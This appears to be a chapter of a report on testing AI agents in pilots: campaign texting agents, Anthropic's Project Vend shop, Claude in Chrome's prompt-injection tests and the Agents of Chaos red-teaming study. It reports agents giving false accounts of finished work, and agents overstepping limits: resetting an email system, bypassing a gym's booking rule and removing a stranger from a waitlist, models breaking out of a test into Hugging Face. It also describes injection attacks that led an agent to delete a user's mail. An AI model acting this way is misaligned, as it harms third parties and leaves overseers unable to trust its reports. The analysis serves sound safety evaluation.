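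The fallback also comes too late unless staff intervene during the conversation. Staff can call a voter the following week to correct a false claim, but this works only if somebody recognised the claim as false and the voter answers.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

Two studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, tested how much conversations with AI could change political opinions. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts.

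When the conversation focused on policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. The median conversation took about six minutes. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that about a third of the overall effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

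These effects are large for political persuasion, but they would change few votes in a small pilot. Suppose, generously, that all 400 people in Parsi's conversations had opposed him and that each point on the scale meant one person in 100 changed sides. A 4-point effect would then move 16 votes, of which about five would remain after a month. At Vector's scale, the same effect would move 1,400 votes, with about 470 remaining after a month. Those votes would be spread over many races, but they could matter in a very close one.

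Campaigns aim to change votes, and voters expect candidates to try. The harm comes if the agent changes votes with false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, gives more reason to worry about that. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers measured participants' opinions before and after.

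Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points compared with a control group, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points. But making more claims also produced more false ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one of the experiments.

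The conversations contained an average of 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. The researchers estimated 22.1 claims per conversation for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with 29.7 per cent inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conversations.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A campaign might therefore be able to make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. It would have to measure accuracy separately, though, because a record of changed opinions wouldn't show whether the model's claims were true.

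Higher Ground Labs suggests measuring success by hours saved and improved conversion, and invites agents that improve over time based on real-world outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sending that one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A campaign that tracked only conversion in its pilot would count this change as an improvement and let the agent contact more voters.

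Vector says it trained its agent in deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening, but the study also casts some doubt on the value of that method. In the experiments, AI was less persuasive when instructed to use deep canvassing than when given the plain instruction. Vector's agent may do better than a model with a single prompt, and some campaigns mainly want to find out what voters think. Even so, many long conversations aren't evidence that the agent persuades anyone.

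In the *Nature* study, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries tested, the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge may be the cause. Whatever the cause, a Republican campaign couldn't rely on a Democratic campaign's clean pilot of the same model and would need to check its own agent's claims. A Democratic campaign couldn't rely on a Republican one's pilot either, because a different candidate brings different material and questions.

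These controlled experiments used recruited participants and models from May 2025 or earlier. Campaigns that restrict an agent to approved material may get fewer false claims than Hackenburg and colleagues did. People who receive an unexpected text may leave the conversation much sooner than study participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain a demanding political discussion outside a study. The low reply rates in 2026 support that doubt.

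### What voters reveal and what they agreed to

Privacy harms are harder to limit, because the voter chooses what to disclose. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, described a woman who had texted with one of its agents for 30 to 45 minutes. She began telling it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, then wrote that she had never told anyone before. The agent had identified itself as a digital assistant at the start, and Santalucia was watching the exchange as it happened.

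Santalucia told the story to illustrate how well the agent listens. It also shows that voters can bring up private matters even when the agent is restricted to certain subjects. The woman knew she was texting with a machine, but may not have known that a person could read the conversation. If a campaign leaks such a transcript, nobody can make it private again, and leaking thousands of them would be much more serious than leaking a list of names and phone numbers.

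A campaign can reduce this risk without ending the pilot. It could tell voters in the first message that staff may read what they write, have the agent steer conversations away from personal confessions, and delete transcripts after a fixed period. Deleting transcripts conflicts with the need to keep records for review, but staff could remove names and personal details from the ones they keep.

Consent is a separate problem, because a voter can object to being part of a trial even if nothing goes wrong. Participants in the *Science* study gave informed consent, and those in the *Nature* study knew what the AI would try to do. A voter whose number is on a campaign's list usually hasn't agreed to a trial or been told what the agent will try to do. Voters can end the contact by replying STOP, but by then the campaign has already included them in its experiment. A voter who replies without knowing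 that the agent is a machine hasn't consented by replying.

Disclosure is a partial remedy. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting company Peerly, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately if they are talking to a persuasive bot. He doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and says a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the purpose of such texting. His company competes with the AI vendors, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who sometimes receives five political texts a day, has a simpler objection. She told NPR that even if a sender claims to be an AI with good information, she has no idea who is behind it.

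A campaign could get real consent by inviting its own supporters to test the agent before it texts anybody else. Supporters are likely to ask friendlier questions than other voters, but staff could fill some of that gap by playing hostile voters. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of the progressive texting company Scale to Win, warns that people can lead chatbots into saying horrific things. Staff can look for such failures in private, before a voter can find one and post a screenshot of what the agent said in the candidate's name.

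A campaign agent that texts voters also affects people it never texts. If it misstates an opponent's record, the opponent can't reply in that private conversation and may never learn that it took place. Voters who had no contact with the agent are still governed by whoever wins. A campaign can't ask a whole electorate to consent to a pilot, so if it wants to respect consent, it has to keep the agent from affecting other people's choices through false claims or wrong voting information.

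### Directions for voting

Explaining how to vote is difficult for a language model, even though it looks like the most factual of the five tasks and the answers are public. The rules differ between states, counties and precincts and change from one election to the next. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong state or year can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

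KJZZ's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that an audit before the midterms found such errors in general chatbots. The Dewey Square Group produced the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

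Error rates varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, which is more dangerous than giving earlier ones because the voter could miss the real deadlines.

Anthropic objected that part of the research used its API, which lets other software use Claude, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the API and the ordinary website and found them similar. The objection would be more reassuring to voters who use the website than to a campaign, because a company that builds an agent on Claude would normally use the API too and would have to supply any missing safeguards itself.

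None of this gives an error rate for campaign agents, which work from approved material and may not search the web. They could do better if the campaign loads the correct rules and updates them, or worse if a voter asks about something the material doesn't cover and the model answers from old training data. During California's primary, some chatbots that didn't search the web discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but had no information about the same person's current run for governor.

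If 5 per cent of Vector's 35,000 conversations included a question about how to vote, and its agents gave misleading answers at the audit's rate of 5.9 per cent, about 100 people would receive an answer that could stop them from voting. They might not find out until they reached the polling place, and the campaign might never hear about it.

A campaign can discover an error rate that high without involving real voters. If 5.9 per cent of answers are misleading and errors are independent, 50 test questions have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one misleading answer. Staff can write the questions and check the answers against official election websites. The questions would have to cover every jurisdiction where the agent will work, because perfect answers about one county's rules are poor evidence that the agent will be accurate about another's.

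An even safer design is for the campaign's texting system to reply to voting questions with a fixed link to the state election office, so that the model doesn't compose an answer. This removes most of the risk, but the system still has to recognise a voting question. A voter who writes "is it too late for me?" during a conversation about taxes may be asking about registration.

Anthropic takes a similar approach on its own website, where a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also reports that two of the company's models responded appropriately to at least 99.8 per cent of 600 election-related requests. Those requests tested whether Claude helped with legitimate work and refused harmful work. A model could score well on them and still give a voter the wrong deadline,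 so a campaign shouldn't treat the score as evidence that Claude knows the rules.

### Limits set by AI companies

A campaign's choice of model also determines which tasks it may give an agent. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use its services for internal work, such as staff memos, event logistics, summaries of public records and polling analysis, and to help draft speeches that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use the services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which voter or donor receives which message, or run a public-facing chatbot.

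This would rule out the texting agents if vendors built them on OpenAI's services. It also affects tasks that look harmless, such as scheduling volunteers. An agent that prepares a rota for staff is acceptable, but one that messages supporters itself is a problem. OpenAI prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution even when a person reviews each one, so human approval wouldn't make a personalised fundraising email acceptable. A thank-you note that advocates nothing may fall outside the prohibition.

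OpenAI says it restricts these uses partly to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason to wait applies even if a particular agent makes no mistakes. OpenAI's published examples include no exception for small trials with voters, so a campaign can't use a successful pilot to earn permission for wider use.

Anthropic, by contrast, counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its tests, though it prohibits deceptive campaigns, misleading voting information and fake content meant to influence politics. One supplier may therefore permit a campaign task that another forbids. Campaigns also set their own limits. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official explained that Gemini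 worked well with the committee's existing tools, which doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes.

It was hard to tell from outside whether campaigns followed the restrictions, and OpenAI enforced them unevenly. The *Washington Post* found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the 2026 cycle. Most of these payments could have been for permitted internal work, but two candidates said in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising. About 30 political committees and parties also paid OpenAI, and the Republican National Committee spent the most, at roughly $9,700.

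In late July and early August, *Post* reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran's campaign, and it wrote several, apparently against OpenAI's rules. It declined when they repeated the request around the start of September. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the same request later that day. Wilson complained that the rules could seem arbitrary, since a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write a social media post promoting it.

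NPR got a similar result when it tested five chatbots before the midterms. All five at first declined to recommend candidates to three invented New York voters. After two or three prompts, including one in which the voter claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's politics, whether the voter was liberal or conservative.

A campaign that wants its agent to work only on volunteer schedules shouldn't rely on the model to refuse other work. It can give the agent access to the rota and the volunteers who agreed to take part, but not to the voter file or the tool that sends texts.

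## What pilots have revealed and what they miss

A campaign that lets an agent arrange volunteer shifts will eventually see it do something unexpected, such as sending one person to two places at once. The surprise becomes useful once staff can explain what went wrong and why, and can test for it. They have then identified a failure mode, a distinct way the agent goes wrong.

Fixing a failure found in a pilot takes five steps. A log records the agent's actions, a reviewer notices something odd in it, and somebody works out the cause. Developers then change the agent or its limits, and repeat the trial to see whether the failure has gone. An organisation that stops halfway knows about the failure but has no reason to think it won't happen again.

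### Selling below cost

The best-documented example is a shop that an agent ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, and described it in *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

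Claudius could search the web and keep notes. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, so its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

An employee asked for a tungsten cube, half as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs. It bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also persuaded it to issue discount codes and give some items away, including a cube.

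The first two steps were easy, because the conversations were on Slack and the accounts showed the losses. For the third, Anthropic suspected that Claudius lacked proper business tools and that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Telling the agent about the problem hadn't worked. When one employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because they were 99 per cent of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A repeat trial is therefore needed to check whether an agent has improved, even when it has promised to.

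Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the changes. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a web browser let it compare suppliers. Anthropic also told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a person. Anthropic added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions.

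In the repeat trial the shop began to make money, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the trial went on. By then Claudius was also selling in New York and London. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Seymour Cash granted about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits.

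Suppose that in a typical week the shop had given 50 discounts of $2 and five refunds of $15, at a cost of $175. If discounts fell by 80 per cent and refunds tripled, the weekly cost would rise to $245. A reviewer who had defined the failure as "too many discounts" would still record a success. The underlying failure was that the agent gave in to customers, who were now getting more refunds in place of discounts.

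Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to the price checks. But it changed several things at about the same time, and its employees had grown tired of haggling, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. A company with several machines could introduce the price check on only half of them and compare the profits.

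### A failure without a diagnosis

The cycle stalled on a stranger episode. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

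Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about an imaginary meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic had a log and plenty of reviewers but never found out what started or ended the episode. The set-up was misleading in places, for example by presenting Slack to Claudius as email, but Anthropic couldn't show that this was the cause. Without a known cause, developers can't choose a specific remedy or recreate the conditions to test one, so they can only wait to see whether it happens again.

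Waiting for an episode like this to happen isn't very informative either. If such episodes occur once a month on average, at random times, a two-week pilot has about a 61 per cent chance of missing them, so a shop that saw nothing strange would have learned little about this failure.

### Different customers and busier days

After months of trying to trick Claudius, Anthropic's employees were losing interest. A week without problems might mean that the agent had become harder to trick or that employees had stopped trying, so Anthropic moved the test to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters could try both the original and the improved set-ups. The reporters talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

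The shop had done well in the office partly because of who its customers were. This matters for any pilot that starts with friendly users, because a large public will include people who persistently ask for free things.

A later test exposed a different weakness, in handling many requests at once. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent it requests. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But with dozens of requests coming in, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It eventually ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

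Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A pilot with ten customers would probably have missed this, even over a year. The organisers could test for it by replaying a busy day's requests within one hour.

Petersson also said the office vending machine had done so well after six months that it became slightly boring, and he doubted people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, but the improvement fits Anthropic's figures. Andon Labs has since given a much larger job to an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

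The rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, whereas the worst outcome for the office fridge was losing some snacks and metal cubes. Luna also hired two employees. In the office, Claudius once offered a colleague a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to do so and the wage was below California's minimum. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so they should still be paid if Luna makes a similar mistake.

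Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor from the news site SFGate in September 2026 found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast. Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months, so nobody can tell whether Luna is the problem without a similar shop run by a person. Andon Labs says it wants to learn where agents fail rather than build a retail chain, but it takes a long time to judge a manager by profit.

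### Attacks on a browser agent

Colleagues and journalists tricked Claudius for fun, but Anthropic had to prepare for criminals when it piloted a browser agent. In August 2025 it offered an extension called Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user, so Claude could encounter a prompt injection in a page or an email.

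Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that, before the pilot began, testers built 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. They ran the agent in a mode that let it act without asking the user. With no new defences, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. In one case, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a message that appeared to come from the user's employer. The message asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary.

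Anthropic then gave Claude better instructions for handling sensitive requests and blocked it from risky kinds of website, such as financial services. It also began testing classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions. The attack success rate fell to 11.2 per cent, and Claude identified the mailbox email as likely phishing. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

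The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic didn't recommend the mode it had tested, and in normal use Claude asked before making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also chose testers without sensitive set-ups and advised them to avoid medical, legal and financial sites. These limits made the pilot safer than the 11.2 per cent rate suggests, but they also made its users less attractive to thieves.

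All these percentages come from staged attacks, so they measure what happens once an attack reaches the agent. Only real use can show how often attacks reach it and what they look like. Suppose the agent read 20 pages a day for each of the 1,000 users over 90 days, or 1.8 million pages, and one page in 100,000 contained an attack. The users would encounter 18 attacks, of which about two would succeed at the 11.2 per cent rate. A user would notice if an attack emptied their inbox but might never notice if it copied a document. Neither Anthropic's announcement of the pilot nor its later announcement of general release gives the number of real attacks users encountered.

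Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December. In 2026 it made the product generally available and let Claude act without approval for each step, with a classifier checking each action first. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the test developed for the pilot now succeeds against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. This is the closest comparison with the 11.2 per cent, though Anthropic has since changed the software around the model and how it grades the results.

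A test that every current model passes can't show which one is safer, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers.

| Model and safeguards | Success rate in the harder test |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

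The second row is the most interesting for anyone planning a pilot. The best safeguards Anthropic had when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the harder test. No one could see this until testers invented better attacks. Most of the later improvement without safeguards came from the models, which Anthropic trains on a growing library of attacks, including some found by monitoring real use.

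In November 2025 Anthropic was also using a different test, in which an automated attacker tries and combines many known techniques. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08 per cent of the time in internal testing of this kind. Such a test measures resistance to techniques that already work, but criminals will keep looking for new ones and can make many attempts. At a success rate of 0.3 per cent, 10,000 attacks that reach the agent would produce 30 successes on average, although Anthropic found that the successful attacks on Fable 5 all involved low-severity scenarios.

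### Agents that twenty researchers tried to break

Staged web pages test one route into an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents in any way they could think of. The agents ran for two weeks on isolated virtual machines, using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email, a chat server, files it could edit and unrestricted use of its machine's command line.

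Researchers testing AI agents found at least ten significant security breaches, several of which needed no technical skill. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained of lost emails and said that time was running out. Ash supplied a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, so it would have passed a test limited to that request. But when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the Social Security number and bank account and medical details.

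Ash also agreed to keep another researcher's secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. It had no tool for deleting emails, so after suggesting alternatives and asking for confirmation, it reset its whole email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

In several cases, an agent reported success when the system's state showed otherwise. Vendo had similarly reported success with supplies it had not bought. A pilot that counts completed tasks from the agent's own reports will record these failures as successes. Reviewers also need to check the mailbox, the bank account or the stockroom.

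The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to help fake the sender of an email and wouldn't send a stranger their configuration files. But Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail. One successful attack proves that a breach is possible, but tests by 20 experts trying to cause trouble reveal little about the failure rate with ordinary users. The study also didn't test long independent work very thoroughly, because the scheduling software was faulty for part of the time and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

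Few businesses would give an agent this much freedom, so the study is more useful as a list of tests to run on a restricted agent before its pilot begins. For example, the refund shop could ask its agent directly for another customer's address, then ask for the whole order record that contains it.

### What ordinary limits hide

Most working agents operate under much tighter limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

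Sixty-eight per cent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Just over half (52 per cent) mainly served employees, 40 per cent mainly served outside customers, and the rest served other software. Teams told the interviewers that they released agents internally first because mistakes there did less harm and supervision was easier. Even when an agent served customers, it usually assisted an expert who checked its work. Teams dealt with security mainly by restricting what an agent could do.

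These limits make a pilot safer, but they also narrow what it can reveal. An agent that stops after ten steps can't fail the way Claudius did after running continuously for weeks. Employees who want the project to succeed are unlikely to invent an emergency to get into someone's email. If the organisation later raises the limit to 200 steps or opens the agent to the public, the pilot's record won't include the failures those changes make possible.

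The survey also found that 74 per cent of the agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them. That works well for mistakes anyone can recognise, such as a badly written letter, but less well for mistakes that take special knowledge to spot. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash both endorsed the idea and had drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions when another employee mentioned that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. If nobody in the office had known about the law, the log would have shown a happy customer and no sign of the legal problem.

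Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own professional networks and studied agents that had reached a pilot or full use. Their main results exclude agents that companies had abandoned, so the survey can't show how often pilots fail or why.

Digiday's *'We got scared'*, an interview with an anonymous executive at an advertising technology firm, describes a pilot that the firm abandoned. In a few days, the firm built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 that read clients' orders and set up, launched and adjusted their campaigns. The firm tried it on a handful of real campaigns without telling the clients, though the firm would have covered any overspending.

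The agent worked, and it spent a few thousand dollars at once. The executive began to worry that the firm could go out of business if the agent added a zero to an amount or made a mistake over a weekend when nobody was watching. The firm shut the agent down after two days. Digiday's introduction attributes the shutdown to potential misuse, but the executive was talking about accidents.

The pilot revealed that the firm had no limit to contain a failure, rather than a failure of the agent itself. A spending cap in the buying platform would have dealt with the extra zero, which a person could also have typed, and a rule that the agent stops when the office closes would have dealt with the weekend problem. The firm could then have continued the trial, but it went back to using people instead.

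A two-day pilot with a few clients would not have tested the agent's hardest work anyway. The executive expected about 4,000 orders within two days at the end of November. If the firm's agent had Vendo's weakness, the weakness would have appeared then, with far more money involved.

### Failures that nobody reports

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an Australian whose AI assistant booked gym classes. The assistant got round the booking system's limit on how far ahead classes could be reserved. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. This was apparently ordinary use rather than a pilot, but booking a gym class is the kind of task people choose for pilots.

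The user wanted a place in a class, so the task could look like a success to them. The person who lost out may have thought the list was moving slowly. A pilot that measured bookings and user satisfaction would count this case as a success. To find the failure, somebody would have to check the gym's records for changes the user hadn't requested.

Even a person who loses out in a pilot may not notice. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in a week-long market. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the company ran four versions in parallel. In two of them every agent used the strong model Opus 4.5, and in the other two some used the smaller Haiku 4.5.

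People with a Haiku agent got worse deals on average and didn't seem to notice. Participants liked the experience, and some said they would pay for a similar service. If Anthropic had run only one market and sent everyone a questionnaire, it would have found no problem. It discovered the disadvantage by comparing the price of the same item when different models sold it, a method that works even if no single deal looks wrong.

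### Which failures a pilot finds

A pilot reveals a failure only if the failure happens and somebody recognises it before the pilot ends. The pilot will reveal about *n* × *p* × *d* failures, where *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the failure rate and *d* is the share of failures that somebody recognises in time.

A pilot can miss a common fault if customers seldom report it. In a pilot of 1,250 refunds, for example, an agent might have two faults that each affect 1 per cent of cases. The first sends customers too little money, and 90 per cent of them complain within a week, so the shop can expect about 11 complaints. The second sends them slightly too much, and only 2 per cent mention it. The shop can expect 0.25 reports of that fault, which means it has a 78 per cent chance of receiving none. The second fault is therefore as hard to find as one that customers always report but that occurs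 in only one case in 5,000.

The shop can improve its chances of finding the second fault without running a longer pilot by auditing refunds instead of waiting for complaints. If it picks 250 refunds at random and checks each against the order and the bank record, it has a 92 per cent chance of finding the fault.

A delay can reduce *d* to zero. If customers dispute wrong charges when their statements arrive 30 days later, a pilot that stops collecting results after two weeks will miss all the disputes. Rare faults are hard to catch because *p* is low, as the rule of three implies. Attacks are even harder to catch, because *p* depends on whether anyone is attempting one.

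| Kind of failure | Example | Would an ordinary pilot find it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible and quick | Selling metal cubes below cost | Yes, usually within days | Reading the log and the accounts |
| Rare | Claiming to be a person in a blazer | Only by luck | Many more runs under similar conditions |
| Slow | Running a shop that never makes a profit | Not if the pilot ends first | Following results after the pilot |
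| Cumulative | Getting a slightly worse price in every deal | Seldom, as each loss is small | Comparing two agents on the same work |
| Adversarial | Obeying instructions hidden in an email | Seldom, with friendly users | Paid attackers, replaced when they run out of ideas |
| Caused by heavy demand | Losing track of orders | Only if the pilot gets busy | Replaying the busiest day |
| Harmful to outsiders | Removing a stranger from a waiting list | Seldom, as the user is satisfied | Checking every record the agent changed |

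Most of the remedies in the last column are tests that an organisation adds to a pilot, and several can run on copied data without affecting anyone. However, an agent may behave differently if a task looks like a test. The audit of finished refunds avoids that problem because the agent has already done the work.

A failure can also move between rows. In the first month with Anthropic's staff, the agent sold below cost often and obviously. Once the price checks were working and the staff had lost interest, the remaining failures from the same weakness came mostly from people deliberately trying to cause them, and Anthropic needed a newsroom to expose them.

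### When the test does the damage

Mistakes during a trial can be serious, though everything so far has assumed they stay small. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The test involved no customers or real work, but its organisers were relying on isolation to keep it harmless.

The stakes of a pilot include whatever the agent could reach if a restriction failed. Suppose the refund shop expects ordinary mistakes to cost $500 during its pilot. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent gets past its restrictions and exposes the customer database, at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss rises by $2,000, four times the cost of the ordinary mistakes. A forecast based only on the size of the refunds would omit this risk.

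Smaller leaks can happen in careful studies too. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated machines that still had internet access. When the owner of one agent, Ash, asked for a post about the previous day, Ash published an account of the secret email on Moltbook, a public network for AI agents. The secret was a made-up password, so no harm followed.

An organisation can test the limits it sets for an agent before it tests the agent itself. An employee at the refund shop can log in with the agent's permissions and try to pay $51 against a $50 cap, open an outside website and read another customer's order. Someone should also press the off-switch and time how long the agent takes to stop. These checks might take an afternoon for a simple agent. If the agent is good at finding security holes, an employee's guesses aren't enough, and the shop would need skilled attackers, human or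 AI, to look for ways past the limits first.

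## When to widen an agent's authority, and the cost of waiting

At the end of a pilot, somebody has to decide whether to widen the agent's authority. Doing so too early exposes more people to faults the pilot missed. Waiting costs money, and in medicine or transport people can die because of the delay. Organisations can make this decision more honestly if they set the criteria for passing before the pilot begins, because people who have spent six months on an agent can find reasons to call almost any result good enough.

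### What a gate should contain

Suppose the refund shop wants its agent to pay refunds under $20 without approval. It could write a gate like this: "The agent may pay these refunds alone once the finance department has audited 300 consecutive proposals and found at most three wrong amounts and no payment to the wrong person. If a later audit finds a payment to the wrong person, employees go back to approving every refund." The gate has a measure, a threshold, a minimum number of cases, an independent judge and a condition for withdrawing the authority.

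The easiest measure is how often the agent agrees with an employee, but it counts the employee's mistakes as correct answers. It also gives a 50-cent disagreement the same weight as a payment to a stranger, so serious errors need a separate limit.

A threshold means little without a human baseline. If two experienced employees agree with each other on 92 per cent of claims, an agent that agrees with one of them on 92 per cent may be as good as the other. Requiring 95 per cent would then hold the agent to a standard the employees don't meet.

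The fewer cases a pilot requires, the more often an agent will pass or fail by luck. If the shop requires 95 per cent agreement over 250 cases, an agent whose true agreement rate is 93 per cent would still pass about one time in ten, and one whose true rate is 96 per cent would fail about one time in five. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 95 per cent, the shop could allow no more than six disagreements.

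Whoever judges whether an agent is ready for more authority should gain nothing from granting it, and should see the original records, since a summary can leave out the awkward cases. A plan to withdraw that authority needs a condition that triggers it and enough staff to take over the agent's work.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published much of the paperwork for a pilot with far higher stakes. The company Doctronic has built an AI system that handles requests to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. State law normally allows only licensed clinicians to decide these requests, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such a rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025 and announced the pilot in January 2026.

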